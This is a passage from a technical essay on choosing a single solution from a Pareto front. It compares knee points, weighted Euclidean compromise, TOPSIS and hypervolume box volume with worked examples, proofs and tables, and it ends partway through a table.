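Yu and Leitmann report that, for two objectives and a convex front, raising p increases the sum of the losses and lowers the worst loss under mild conditions. They interpret p as a balance between the group's total and the regret of its worst-off member. On the example front, going from p = 1 to p = ∞ lowers the worst loss by 0.118 and adds only 0.014 to the sum, with about three quarters of the improvement coming between p = 1 and p = 2. The follow-up paper *Some New Results on Compromise Solutions for Group Decision Problems* constructs an example to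 show that these results hardly ever carry over to three or more objectives, where a higher p need not give a lower worst loss.

### The Euclidean compromise

The Euclidean compromise has a simple geometric condition. Draw a circle around the utopia point (0, 0) and let it grow until it first touches the front. At the point (x, y) the circle has slope −x/y, and where the two curves touch, the front has the same slope. At the Euclidean compromise, therefore,

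trade-off rate = x / y

On the example front, y = 1 − √x and the trade-off rate is 1/(2√x). Setting this rate equal to x/y and writing s for √x gives 2s³ + s − 1 = 0, which has one real solution, s ≈ 0.590. This gives x ≈ 0.348 and y ≈ 0.410, where the trade-off rate and x/y are both about 0.85.

The same argument for any finite p gives a trade-off rate of (w₁/w₂)(x/y)^(p − 1). For p = 1 this is w₁/w₂, the condition for a weighted sum. For large p, even a small difference between x and y makes this rate very large or very small, which pushes the closest point towards equal losses.

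*Towards Explainable TOPSIS* (Susmaga, Szczęch and Brzezinski, 2023) proves that, for n losses, the squared Euclidean distance equals n times the sum of the squared mean loss and the squared standard deviation of the losses. The distance therefore penalises uneven losses as well as a high mean loss. On the example front, the closest point for p = 1 has a mean loss of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.125. The closest point by Euclidean distance has a slightly higher mean loss, 0.379, but a much lower standard deviation, 0.031.

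The Euclidean choice does not reduce the standard deviation of the losses to zero. *CrystalMO-TuRBO* describes its Euclidean choice as the solution that most evenly balances the X-ray and neutron data, but in general that description fits the equal-loss point better. However, a finite list may not contain an equal-loss point. Among the four cars, the BMW is closest to the utopia point for every p, with a loss of 0.48 on price and 0.20 on speed.

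### Weights in practice

Weights let a decision maker explicitly favour one objective. *Towards Autonomous Commissioning of Industrial Drives via Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) tunes motor controllers for two measures of tracking error, overshoot and oscillation. It first removes controllers that exceed any user-set limits on overshoot or oscillation, then selects the one with the smallest weighted Euclidean distance to the utopia point. The user chooses among three preset weightings, and so can use the same front for machines with different requirements.

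*Physics-Informed Bayesian Optimization Warm-Starts for Sequential Convex Programming in Asteroid Surface Hopping* (2026) derives its weight from the problem. A spacecraft hops between sites on an asteroid, and the method computes a trajectory for each of nine flight times between 1.5 and 4.5 hours, seeking a short flight and a high remaining mass. The weight on the squared fuel loss is the spacecraft's full mass divided by its propellant mass, so fuel matters more when propellant makes up less of the spacecraft's mass. If propellant is a quarter of the mass, the weight is 4. On the example front, putting that weight on x would move the Euclidean compromise from (0.348, 0.410) to (0.174, 0.582).

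The paper rejects the rule of choosing the knee farthest from the line between the ends of the front because, for the asteroid Eros, that rule selected short flights that burned a lot of fuel. This is a fair reason to reject a rule, but it means a preference for saving fuel determined the choice of formula.

Comparing weights across papers requires checking whether they are applied before or after the loss is squared. In both of these papers, the weight multiplies the squared loss. A weight applied before squaring is itself squared, so a weight of 2 there equals a weight of 4 applied afterwards.

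### Which points the rule can return

For any finite p and positive weights, the solution closest to the utopia point is Pareto-optimal. If solution B dominates solution A, none of B's losses exceeds A's and at least one is smaller. B therefore has the smaller weighted sum of powers, so A cannot be the closest.

Ties are also rare. Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026) prove in *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* that for almost every choice of positive weights, all solutions that minimise a weighted sum have the same objective values. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the objectives. Minimising a distance with finite p is the same as minimising a weighted sum of xᵖ and yᵖ, so the theorem covers it too. Equal weights can be one of the exceptions, as they are for p = 1 on a straight front.

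The guarantee weakens at p = ∞. In the three-objective table of the previous section, P, with losses (0.3, 0.3, 0.5), and Q, with losses (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), tie because both have a worst loss of 0.5. A new design R with losses (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) would tie with them, although both dominate it. R would be only weakly Pareto-optimal, which means that no other design improves on it in every objective. A search that minimises the worst loss could return R.

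The usual fix, given by Luque, Ruiz and colleagues in *On the Use of the Lp Distance in Reference Point-based Approaches*, is to add a small multiple of the sum of the losses to the worst loss. With a multiple of 0.01, R scores 0.515, P 0.511 and Q 0.510, so Q is chosen because its score is lowest. On the example front, the choice stays at the equal-loss point for any multiple up to about 4.2.

The problem also disappears if the search covers only the front. *Pareto-Optimal Hypersonic Vehicle Design with Canonical-Coordinate Neural Operator Surrogates* (2026) first finds that every angle of attack between −6.2° and 14° is Pareto-optimal for drag, lift and heating, and then chooses the angle closest to the utopia point. That angle is Pareto-optimal whatever the weights and p, because the search excludes dominated angles.

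The guarantee for finite p requires a target that no solution beats on any objective. The utopia point meets this condition by definition, but a user's own target may not. Luque and colleagues give an example with two scores to maximise and a target of (0.9, 0.8). Solution B, at (0.3, 0.95), beats solution A, at (0.2, 0.81), on both scores. Yet A is closer to the target in Manhattan distance, at 0.71 against 0.75 for B, because the distance counts overshoot as an error and B overshoots the second target by more. Counting only shortfalls corrects this, giving 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B.

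### Concave fronts

On a concave front, whether the rule can select an interior point depends on p. On Frommann's concave curve, p = 1 selects an end point, as any weighted sum does. Euclidean distance (p = 2) selects the interior point (0.583, 0.538), which is 0.79 from the utopia point, while both end points are at a distance of 1.

However, a finite exponent can be too small for some fronts. The front x³ + y³ = 1 bulges out further than a circle. Its equal-loss point, (0.794, 0.794), is at a Euclidean distance of 1.12 from the utopia point, while its ends are at a distance of 1, so p = 2 selects an end. Changing the weights does not help, because the front is still concave when plotted in x² and y². With p = 4 and equal weights, the rule selects the equal-loss point. *A note on weighted criteria methods for compromise solutions in multi-objective optimization* (1996) recommends generalised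 criteria of this kind for fronts where linear weights fail.

Emmerich and Deutz note that only p = ∞ can reach every point on any front. If both losses at a point are positive, weights inversely proportional to them select that point. For example, weights of 2 and 1 select (0.25, 0.50) on the example front. The drawback of p = ∞ is the weak optimality described above.

### TOPSIS

TOPSIS, the Technique for Order Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution, also rewards distance from the worst point. *TOPSIS-RAD* (2026) traces it to Hwang and Yoon in 1981. The method rescales and weights the criteria, fixes an ideal and an anti-ideal point, measures the Euclidean distance of each alternative to both, and ranks the alternatives by their relative closeness:

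closeness = d₋ / (d₊ + d₋)

Here d₊ is the distance to the ideal point and d₋ is the distance to the anti-ideal point. For normalised losses, the ideal point is the utopia point (0, 0) and the anti-ideal point is the nadir point (1, 1). The closeness is 1 at the utopia point and 0 at the nadir point. On the example front, it is highest at about (0.318, 0.436).

| Point | Distance to utopia | Distance to nadir | Closeness |
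|---|---|---|---|
| (0.250, 0.500), p = 1 | 0.559 | 0.901 | 0.617 |
| (0.318, 0.436), TOPSIS | 0.540 | 0.885 | 0.621 |
| (0.348, 0.410), p = 2 | 0.538 | 0.879 | 0.620 |
| (0.382, 0.382), p = ∞ | 0.540 | 0.874 | 0.618 |

TOPSIS falls between p = 1 and p = 2 because uneven losses increase a solution's distance from both the utopia point, which counts against it, and the nadir point, which counts in its favour.

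*Utility Inspired Generalizations of TOPSIS* (Szczęch and Susmaga, 2025) shows that, with equal weights, unevenness between the losses lowers the closeness if the mean normalised loss is below one half, has no effect at exactly one half, and raises the closeness above that. For example, losses of (0.7, 0.7) give a closeness of 0.30, while (0.4, 1.0), with the same mean, gives 0.36. The uneven solution ranks higher even though it is as bad as possible on the second objective.

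With two equally weighted objectives, each point on a straight front is as far from the utopia point as from the nadir point, so all points, including the ends, tie with a closeness of 0.5. On a concave front, every interior point is closer to the nadir point, so its closeness is below 0.5 and TOPSIS selects an end, as the weighted sum does. Using only the Euclidean distance to the utopia point works better on Frommann's concave curve. Szczęch and Susmaga object that standard TOPSIS gives the decision maker no control over the effect of unevenness, and they propose versions with a parameter that sets it.

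*Multiobjective optimization-based design and dispatch of islanded, hybrid microgrids* (2026) applies both rules to power systems for off-grid communities in sub-Saharan Africa. On one front, TOPSIS with four times the weight on cost chose a system that produces electricity at 0.195 US dollars per kilowatt-hour. The Euclidean compromise chose one with a battery about 15% larger, at 0.217 dollars. The two rules used different weights as well as different formulas, so the gap does not isolate the effect of TOPSIS. Standard TOPSIS multiplies each criterion by its weight before squaring, so a weight of four multiplies the squared loss by sixteen.

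### Distances between unlike objectives

With all these methods, it is unclear what the "distance" measures when one objective is a cost in euros and another is a number of accidents. Marler and Arora (2004), in *Survey of multi-objective optimization methods for engineering*, acknowledge that these formulas cannot represent closeness when the objectives have different units. They propose making the objectives dimensionless first.

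Normalisation makes the sum computable, but it also sets an exchange rate between the objectives. Suppose the designs on a front for a road junction cost between 10 and 12 million euros, with between 1 and 9 expected deaths over the junction's lifetime. After normalisation, 2 million euros weigh as much as 8 deaths, so with p = 1 the rule values each death avoided at 250,000 euros. This figure comes only from the two ranges. The same problem arises when Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, use TOPSIS to choose among insurance pricing models by accuracy and three kinds of fairness, which also have no natural common unit.

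Yu and Leitmann raise a related objection to their own method. Pareto dominance ranks few pairs of outcomes when there are many objectives. With six, only 1/64 of all directions make an outcome worse on every objective. A distance divides all directions into better and worse, so almost all of its rankings come from the formula rather than from dominance. A decision maker may not accept these rankings, and Yu and Leitmann warn against fitting the problem to the model, or having to "cut off the feet in order to wear a given pair of shoes".

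The best reply is to drop the geometry and treat p as a stated attitude to imbalance. In Yu's group problem, a low p favours the total and a high p protects whoever loses most, and neither claim depends on a physical distance. One can even ask for p directly. Suppose a person is indifferent between a loss of a on one objective, with the other at its best, and a loss of b on both. Then aᵖ = 2bᵖ, so

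p = ln 2 / ln(a/b)

If a single loss of 0.50 is as bad as two losses of 0.25, p is 1. If it is as bad as two losses of 0.40, p is about 3.1, and if it is as bad as two losses of 0.50, p is infinite.

This reply answers the complaint about straight lines, but it doesn't settle how much loss on one objective equals a given loss on the other. A loss of 0.25 on each objective is meaningful only once someone has accepted the two ranges as equivalent. Paparella and colleagues observe that "closest" nearly always refers to Euclidean distance. People who use this default accept, though they seldom say so, that a loss of 0.50 on one objective is exactly as bad as a loss of 0.354 on each of the two.

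## Largest volume: the product of gains over a reference point

The volume rule rewards gains over a bad outcome, the reference point, whereas the distance rule penalises losses from the best imaginable outcome. The volume measure comes from hypervolume, which scores whole sets of solutions.

### From a whole front to one box

Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, define the hypervolume of a set of solutions as the size of a region. The region contains every outcome that is at least as good as the reference point on every objective and that some solution in the set matches or beats on every objective. With two objectives, this size is an area. The hypervolume grows when the solutions move closer to the true front and when they cover more of it, so researchers use it to rank optimisation algorithms.

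With two losses, the region is a staircase of strips. When the solutions are sorted by x, each one adds a strip that runs sideways from its own x to the next solution's x, and upwards from its own y to the reference point's y. The last strip ends at the reference point's x. The example front has x = s² and y = 1 − s. With the nadir point (1, 1) as the reference point, the 11 solutions at s = 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1 give strips with a total area of 0.615. The continuous front covers 2/3, so the 11 solutions cover 92% of that area.

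A set with only one solution has only one strip, a rectangle between the solution and the reference point. Its area is the box volume:

(r₁ − x)(r₂ − y)

r₁ and r₂ are the coordinates of the reference point. With the nadir point as reference, the formula becomes (1 − x)(1 − y). Each factor is the solution's gain on one objective, and each further objective adds a factor. The volume rule selects the solution with the largest product. John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem also maximises this product.

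Computing the hypervolume of a whole set becomes very slow as the number of objectives grows, and Guerreiro and colleagues do not expect any algorithm to be efficient for every number of objectives. The volume of a single solution's box needs only one more multiplication for each extra objective, and Miranda and Von Zuben (2016), in *Single-Solution Hypervolume Maximization and its use for Improving Generalization of Neural Networks*, note that it takes no longer to compute than a weighted sum.

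### Why a product favours balance

Increasing any one gain by 10% increases the product by 10%. The same absolute improvement therefore raises the product more on the objective with the smaller gain. A solution with gains of 0.80 and 0.20 has a box volume of 0.16. Adding 0.05 to the larger gain raises the volume to 0.17, while adding 0.05 to the smaller one raises it to 0.20. Two gains of 0.50 have the same sum as 0.80 and 0.20 but a larger product, 0.25.

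With two objectives, the box volume equals the square of the mean gain minus the square of the standard deviation of the gains. At (0.25, 0.50) on the example front, the mean gain is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.125, so the volume is 0.391 − 0.016 = 0.375. Like the Euclidean distance, the product therefore penalises uneven gains as well as a low mean.

A solution with no gain on one objective scores zero, however well it does on the others. Among the cars, the Beetle and the Ferrari both score zero when the nadir point is the reference, because each has the worst value on the front for one objective. The BMW has the highest score, 0.41.

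The zero scores at the ends of the front can lead to a strange choice. A buyer who refuses silver cars is left with the Beetle, the Lincoln and the Ferrari. The Beetle and the Ferrari are at the ends, so their box volumes are zero. The Lincoln gains 0.41 on price and 0.09 on speed, so its volume is 0.037 and the rule selects it, although it costs twenty times as much as the Beetle and is only 10 km/h faster. No weighted sum can select the Lincoln, so the volume rule can reach unsupported points. A reference point slightly worse than the nadir would give the other two cars positive scores.

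If the buyer also rejects the Lincoln, the rule cannot choose between the Beetle and the Ferrari because both score zero. Paquete, Schulze and Stiglmayr (2020) prove in *Computing Representations using Hypervolume Scalarizations* that the solution with the largest product is Pareto-optimal if all its gains are positive. Otherwise, a dominated solution can tie for the largest product. For example, a car that costs 100,000 euros and reaches 200 km/h would tie with the Ferrari at zero, although the Ferrari dominates it.

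Miranda and Von Zuben use the emphasis on small gains to train neural networks. They treat the loss on each training example as a separate objective and maximise the logarithm of the box volume, which is the sum of the logarithms of the gains. The derivative of log(r − f) with respect to the loss f is −1/(r − f), so each example gets a weight of 1 divided by its gain, and the examples with the highest losses get the largest weights.

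They tested this on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The best network misclassified 20% fewer test images than one trained on the mean loss, even though they had tuned the learning rate and momentum for the mean loss. This result, from one type of network on one dataset, suggests that attention to the worst cases can help training, but the experiment did not test the volume rule as a way to choose among finished solutions.

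### The condition for two objectives

The point with the largest box volume on a smooth front satisfies a simple condition. Suppose that a small step along the front increases x by d. If the trade-off rate is t, the step reduces y by td. The gain on x, which is 1 − x, shrinks by the fraction d/(1 − x), and the gain on y grows by the fraction td/(1 − y). At the maximum, the two fractions are equal, so

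trade-off rate = (1 − y) / (1 − x)

On the example front, the trade-off rate is 1/(2√x) and 1 − y is √x, so the condition becomes 1 − x = 2x. This gives x = 1/3 and y = 0.423, where the trade-off rate is 0.87. The box at this point has sides of 0.667 and 0.577 and an area of 0.385. The condition for the Euclidean compromise is similar, but its right-hand side is the ratio of the losses, x/y.

Schultes, Stiglmayr and colleagues (2020) use the product in *Hypervolume Scalarization for Shape Optimization* to design a ceramic component under tension, where a thicker part is less likely to break but needs more material. They improve the shape step by step, following the gradient of the product. This gradient is a weighted sum of the two objectives' gradients, and the weight on each objective is the current gain on the other. The method therefore works like a weighted sum whose weights change at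 each step. On the example front, the weights settle at 0.464 for x and 0.536 for y.

The contour lines of the weighted sum are straight, while those of the product are hyperbolas that bulge toward the reference point. A hyperbola can touch a front that bulges in the same direction, so the product can select interior points of a concave front. On x³ + y³ = 1, where the Euclidean distance selects an end, the largest box is at the equal-loss point (0.794, 0.794).

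Schultes and colleagues explain this by calling the product a concave function, but it is not concave. When both gains rise together from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6, the product rises from 0.04 to 0.16 to 0.36. The second increase is larger than the first, which is impossible for a concave function over equal steps. Their conclusion still holds because it depends only on the shape of the contour lines.

### Box volume, exclusive contribution and a true cube

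Three quantities have similar names. Box volume, which some papers call inclusive hypervolume, is calculated for one solution alone. Exclusive contribution is the volume that a set would lose without the solution. Paparella and colleagues call the box a hypercube, but a hypercube has equal sides, and the size of the largest one that fits in the box depends only on the smallest gain.

With two objectives, the exclusive contribution of a solution is the area of a rectangle. Its width is the distance in x to the next solution on the right, and its height is the distance in y to the next solution on the left. At the ends of the front, the reference point replaces the missing neighbour. The table gives all three measures for the 11 points of the example front, with the nadir point as reference.

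| Point | Box volume | Exclusive contribution | Side of the largest square |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.01, 0.90) | 0.099 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| (0.04, 0.80) | 0.192 | 0.005 | 0.20 |
| (0.09, 0.70) | 0.273 | 0.007 | 0.30 |
| (0.16, 0.60) | 0.336 | 0.009 | 0.40 |
| (0.25, 0.50) | 0.375 | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| (0.36, 0.40) | 0.384 | 0.013 | 0.60 |
| (0.49, 0.30) | 0.357 | 0.015 | 0.51 |
| (0.64, 0.20) | 0.288 | 0.017 | 0.36 |
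| (0.81, 0.10) | 0.171 | 0.019 | 0.19 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Box volume selects (0.36, 0.40), the listed point closest to the continuous optimum. Exclusive contribution selects (0.81, 0.10), where the box volume is less than half as large. The contributions increase steadily with x because neighbouring points are 0.10 apart in y but increasingly far apart in x.

The choice by exclusive contribution depends on which other solutions are in the list. Adding the point (0.9025, 0.05) cuts the contribution of (0.81, 0.10) to 0.009, so (0.64, 0.20) is chosen instead. If the list has 11 points evenly spaced in x, the choice is (0.10, 0.68), near the opposite end of the front. Choosing by box volume from that list gives (0.30, 0.45), which is still close to the optimum.

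A dominated solution can reduce another solution's contribution. The BMW contributes 0.38 to the set of four cars, not 0.41, because the Lincoln would still cover part of the BMW's box if the BMW were gone.

Exclusive contribution suits an evolutionary algorithm that has to discard one solution. The algorithm should discard the one whose loss does the least damage to the set, and losing a solution with close neighbours does little damage. A person who will use only one solution has no reason to penalise it for having close neighbours.

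A true cube gives a third choice. With two objectives, the cube is a square that grows from the nadir point toward the utopia point. Its leading corner moves along the diagonal, where both losses are equal, and meets the example front at (0.382, 0.382), when the side is 0.618. That point is the equal-loss point, which the distance rule selects for p = ∞. The 11-point list does not contain it, and there the square selects (0.36, 0.40), the same point as box volume. The two measures can therefore agree on a short list even though they select different points on the full front.

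Schultes and colleagues use "hypervolume scalarization" for the product of the gains, but *Random Hypervolume Scalarizations for Provable Multi-Objective Black Box Optimization* (2020) uses it for the smallest weighted gain raised to the power k, where k is the number of objectives. With equal weights, the second definition ranks solutions by the largest cube that fits between the reference point and the solution.

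The paper also relates the two. With two objectives, the weights correspond to the direction of a ray from the reference point, and the score is the squared length of the ray inside the solution's box. Averaged over all directions between the two axes, the squared length equals the area of the box multiplied by 4/π. The box volume therefore reflects every direction, while the cube uses only the diagonal ray. For a set of solutions, averaging the squared length of the longest ray in each direction gives a value proportional to the set's hypervolume.

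### What the theory says about the best single point

In *Hypervolume-based Multiobjective Optimization*, Auger, Bader and colleagues study which set of a given size has the largest hypervolume on a front with two objectives. They prove that, at every point of the best set that is not an end of the front, the trade-off rate equals the height of the point's exclusive rectangle divided by its width. A set of one point has no neighbours, so its rectangle reaches to the reference point and the trade-off rate equals (r₂ − y)/(r₁ − x), which is the box-volume condition from above, for any reference point.

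On the straight front y = 1 − x, the product of gains is largest at (0.5, 0.5) if the reference point has equal coordinates. All points of this front tie under the boundary-distance rule, but the product breaks the tie because it is larger when the gains are more even.

A best single point does not always exist. Auger and colleagues construct a front that follows y = 1.2 − x up to and including x = 0.5 and y = 1 − x after that. The box grows as x approaches 0.5 from the right, but at x = 0.5, y jumps up by 0.2 and the box shrinks, so no point on the front reaches the maximum. This cannot happen on a continuous front or in a finite list.

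The best single point also need not belong to the best larger set. On the example front, the best pair is (0.181, 0.575) and (0.542, 0.264), with a hypervolume of 0.491. The best single point, (0.333, 0.423), lies between them. A greedy method that keeps this point and adds the best companion, (0.642, 0.199), reaches only 0.465, about 95% of the optimum. Paquete and colleagues use such a greedy method to choose a small representative set. A general theorem guarantees that the method achieves at least 63% of the best possible hypervolume, and it usually does much better.

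Other researchers had already argued that maximising hypervolume favours knees, and the theory partly supports them. Auger and colleagues show that, as the number of points goes to infinity, the set that maximises hypervolume is densest where the trade-off rate along the front is 1. They describe this as an emphasis on knee points.

On the example front, that place is the boundary-distance knee (0.25, 0.50), but the emphasis is weak. Their formula gives a density of 0.75 there and 0.67 at the right end, scaled so that the total over the whole front is 1. The result also describes large sets. The best single point has a trade-off rate of 0.87, so the volume rule does not select the boundary-distance knee.

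### The claim that favouring knees favours hypervolume

Zhang, Tian and Jin (2014), in *A Knee Point-Driven Evolutionary Algorithm for Many-Objective Optimization*, argue that preferring knees is approximately the same as preferring a large hypervolume. They address problems with more than three objectives, where few solutions dominate one another and an evolutionary algorithm needs another way to decide which ones to keep. Their algorithm, KnEA, keeps the solutions in each neighbourhood that are farthest from the line or plane through the ends of the current front. These are local knees of a population that is still evolving, and they may be far from the knees of the true front.

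In this example, an algorithm must keep four of five solutions, each with two losses: (1, 16), (6, 11), (7, 7), (11, 6) and (16, 1). A rule that favours spread would drop (7, 7), which leaves a hypervolume of 139 when the reference point is (18, 18). Dropping (6, 11) instead keeps the knee (7, 7) and gives a hypervolume of 150.

Zhang and colleagues then move the knee sideways from (6, 7) to (10, 7), toward the line through the ends, and the hypervolume of the set falls from 159 to 123. This second step is weak evidence because each new position is worse on the first loss and no better on the second. The old position therefore dominates the new one, and any measure that respects dominance would fall.

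The 11-point example front shows that the two preferences can differ. The points (0.01, 0.90) and (0.81, 0.10) are equally far from the line between the ends, but the second contributes six times as much hypervolume. The boundary-distance knee, (0.25, 0.50), has only the fifth-largest contribution. Zhang and colleagues state their claim as a hypothesis, and the example supports treating it as one.

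KnEA was tested on 16 benchmark problems with 2 to 10 objectives against four other algorithms, including HypE, which selects solutions by their hypervolume. On nine of the problems, tested in 45 versions, performance was measured by hypervolume. KnEA had the best result on 22 versions and HypE on 5. KnEA was also much faster, because finding knees takes far less computation than measuring hypervolume.

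This is good evidence that KnEA is useful, but weaker evidence for the hypothesis. With more than two objectives, HypE estimated hypervolume from 10,000 random samples, so its poor results may come from the estimates. GrEA and NSGA-III, which do not look for knees, also did much better than HypE on many of the problems with more objectives.

The claim is therefore about which solutions an algorithm should keep during a search, judged by the hypervolume of the set they form. It does not mean that the knee of a finished front has the largest box volume. The knee does have the largest volume in the five-solution example, with 121 against 84 for the next best, but on the example front its volume of 0.375 is slightly below the maximum of 0.385.

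## Where the three rules agree and where they part

The three rules select different points on the example front. The knee is at (0.250, 0.500), the largest-volume point at (0.333, 0.423) and the Euclidean compromise at (0.348, 0.410). Here "knee" means the boundary-distance knee, and the volume rule measures gains from the nadir point (1, 1). On any smooth convex front with two objectives, the largest-volume point lies between the knee and the Euclidean compromise, unless all three coincide.

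### The trade-off rate each rule requires

Each rule selects the point on such a front where the trade-off rate equals a certain value. This value is always 1 for the knee, but for the other two rules it depends on the losses at the point.

| Rule | Trade-off rate required at (x, y) |
|---|---|
| Knee | 1 |
| Largest volume | (1 − y) / (1 − x) |
| Euclidean compromise | x / y |

When the two losses are equal, all three rules require a trade-off rate of 1, so a knee with equal losses is also the volume point and the Euclidean compromise. This happens on every symmetric convex front, because exchanging the two losses leaves the front unchanged, so its only knee must lie on the diagonal. The three rules also agree on an asymmetric convex front if its trade-off rate is 1 where the losses are equal.

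On a smooth front that bends throughout, any two of the rules can agree only where x = y. If (1 − y)/(1 − x) or x/y equals 1, then x = y. If the two ratios equal each other, then x(1 − x) = y(1 − y), which holds only if x = y or x + y = 1. The second case is the straight line between the ends, and the interior of a convex front lies below that line. The three rules therefore select either the same point or three different points.

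### The order on a convex front

If x is smaller than y at the knee, as on the example front, then the knee comes first along the front, followed by the volume point, the Euclidean compromise and the equal-loss point. The proof compares the front's trade-off rate with the rate each rule requires.

1. The actual rate is 1 at the knee. It falls as x increases, because the front is convex, so it is below 1 at the equal-loss point.
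2. Both x/y and (1 − y)/(1 − x) rise along the same stretch, because x grows and y shrinks. They are below 1 at the knee and reach 1 at the equal-loss point. The falling actual rate therefore meets each of them exactly once in between. Before the meeting point, the actual rate is higher than the required one and a further step improves the score. After it, a further step makes the score worse, so the meeting point is the rule's choice.
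3. On this stretch, x is below y and x + y is below 1, so the product (y − x)(1 − x − y) is positive. Multiplied out, this says that x(1 − x) is less than y(1 − y), and dividing by y(1 − x) gives x/y < (1 − y)/(1 − x). The volume rule requires the higher rate, so the falling actual rate meets it first.

If x is larger than y at the knee, the same proof works with the two losses swapped. The rates on the example front show the crossings.

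| Point | Actual rate | Required for volume | Required for Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.250, 0.500), knee | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| (0.333, 0.423), volume | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| (0.348, 0.410), Euclidean | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| (0.382, 0.382), equal loss | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The same argument applies to distances with any exponent p. With equal weights, the required rate is (x/y)^(p − 1), which falls as p rises when x is below y. The closest point therefore moves steadily from the knee at p = 1 to the equal-loss point at p = ∞. The volume rule's required rate always lies between x/y and 1, the rates for p = 2 and p = 1, so the volume point is the closest point for some exponent between 1 and 2. On the example front that exponent is about 1.6.

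### Why volume falls in the middle

An identity explains the order without any calculus. Write g for the gap 1 − x − y between a solution and the line through the ends, and D for the squared Euclidean distance x² + y². Then

box volume = (1 + g² − D) / 2

The knee has the largest g, and the Euclidean compromise has the smallest D. The volume increases with g² and decreases with D, so the volume rule selects a compromise between the other two. At the knee of the example front, g² is 0.0625 and D is 0.3125, which gives a volume of 0.375.

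The order therefore holds for finite lists as well as smooth curves, provided that no solution lies beyond the line between the ends. The knee's gap is at least as large as the volume point's, so the volume point can have the largest box only if its D is no larger than the knee's. The Euclidean compromise's D is no larger than the volume point's, so the volume point's gap must be at least as large as the compromise's. If one solution is both the knee and the Euclidean compromise, no other solution can have a larger box, which is why all three rules select the BMW.

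TOPSIS ranks solutions by g/D, because the squared ratio of a solution's distance from the nadir point to its distance from the utopia point is 1 + 2g/D. On a convex front, its choice lies between the knee and the Euclidean compromise.

### The same order in bargaining theory

Economists had already found part of this order in two-party bargaining. Each party's gain over having no agreement corresponds to 1 − x or 1 − y, where x and y are the normalised losses. The utilitarian solution, which has the largest sum of gains, is then the knee. The egalitarian solution, which has equal gains, is the equal-loss point, and the Nash solution, which has the largest product of gains, is the volume point.

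*The Nash bargaining solution* (Rachmilevitch, 2023) gives a short proof that the Nash solution for two parties lies between the other two. The result goes back to Lloyd Shapley, who showed in 1969 that one can always rescale the two parties' gains so that the Nash point has both the largest sum and equal gains. Cao proved the version for normalised gains in 1982.

Researchers disagree about whether the Nash solution is more utilitarian or more egalitarian. H. W. Brock argued in 1979 that it is egalitarian, while Rachmilevitch (2015) argued the opposite in *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian*. The 2023 paper reconciles the two views with a test for two parties dividing a pie. At the Nash solution, the ratio of marginal gain to total gain is the same for both parties. If this ratio is below 1, the solution is closer to the utilitarian point, and if it is above 1, it is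 closer to the egalitarian point. "Closer" is relative to a midpoint that gives the two aims equal weight.

The example front is a limiting case of this problem, in which one party's gain equals its share of the pie and the other's equals the square root of its share. The ratio at the Nash solution is 1.5, so the volume point should be on the egalitarian side of the midpoint. The midpoint is at x = 0.319 and the volume point is at x = 0.333, which is on that side. On other fronts the volume point can be closer to the knee.

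In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nalebuff (2019) observes that Nash's axioms give different results depending on whether the parties describe outcomes as gains over no agreement or as sacrifices from an ideal. The volume rule uses the first description and the distance rule the second. Nalebuff shows that, after normalisation, any solution that is the same under both descriptions lies between the utilitarian point and the point of equal sacrifice. On a smooth convex front, the volume point and the Euclidean compromise also lie in this interval, although each rule uses only one of the descriptions.

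### Corners

At a corner of the front, the trade-off rate drops abruptly from one value on the left to a lower one on the right. A rule selects the corner if its required rate lies between these two values, because a step in either direction then makes the score worse. Different rules can therefore select the same corner even when its losses are unequal.

The fronts in the table consist of two straight lines that join the corner to (0, 1) and (1, 0).

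| Corner | Rate on the left | Rate on the right | Knee requires | Volume requires | Euclidean requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.3) | 3.50 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| (0.1, 0.4) | 6.00 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| (0.1, 0.6) | 4.00 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.17 |

When the corner is at (0.2, 0.3), all three required rates lie between 0.38 and 3.50, so all three rules select the corner. Minimizing the distance to the utopia point also gives the corner for any exponent up to about 3.4. The equal-loss point, however, is at (0.273, 0.273).

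With the corner at (0.1, 0.4), the knee and the volume point stay at the corner and the Euclidean compromise moves to (0.165, 0.371).

When the corner is at (0.1, 0.6), only the knee point stays there. The volume point moves right to (0.25, 0.50), where the required rate reaches 0.67, and the Euclidean compromise moves further, to (0.308, 0.462). The knee point has the smallest sum of losses, 0.70, against 0.75 for the volume point and 0.77 for the Euclidean compromise, but it also has the largest loss on the second objective, 0.60.

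For fronts of this kind, the knee is at the corner (a, b) whenever a + b is below 1. The volume rule selects the corner if neither loss exceeds 0.5, because the condition on the right, (1 − b)/(1 − a) ≥ b/(1 − a), reduces to b ≤ 0.5, and the condition on the left reduces to a ≤ 0.5. The Euclidean rule selects the corner if a² + b² exceeds neither a nor b, which is a stricter test.

The BMW, with losses of 0.48 and 0.20, passes the volume test but fails the Euclidean one, because the squares of its losses sum to 0.27. This doesn't matter to someone buying one car, who can't buy a mixture of two. But if a company buys 100 cars and judges the fleet by its average price and average top speed, mixtures fill in the lines between the cars. The knee and volume rules still select 100 BMWs, while the Euclidean rule selects 91 BMWs and 9 Beetles, which reduces the distance to the utopia point from 0.523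 to 0.516. Whether the rules agree therefore depends partly on whether solutions can be mixed.

### Straight and nearly straight fronts

On the straight front y = 1 − x, the knee is undefined, but the distance and volume rules rank all the points identically. Since g = 0 on this front, the identity gives a box volume of (1 − D)/2. A smaller distance therefore always means a larger box, and both rules select (0.5, 0.5).

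A nearly straight front still has a knee, but the knee can be far from the points the other two rules select. The front y = 1 − 0.9x − 0.1√x has the same ends as the example front, but its gap from the straight line joining those ends is one tenth as large at every x.

| Rule | Example front | Front with one tenth of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Knee | (0.250, 0.500) | (0.250, 0.725) |
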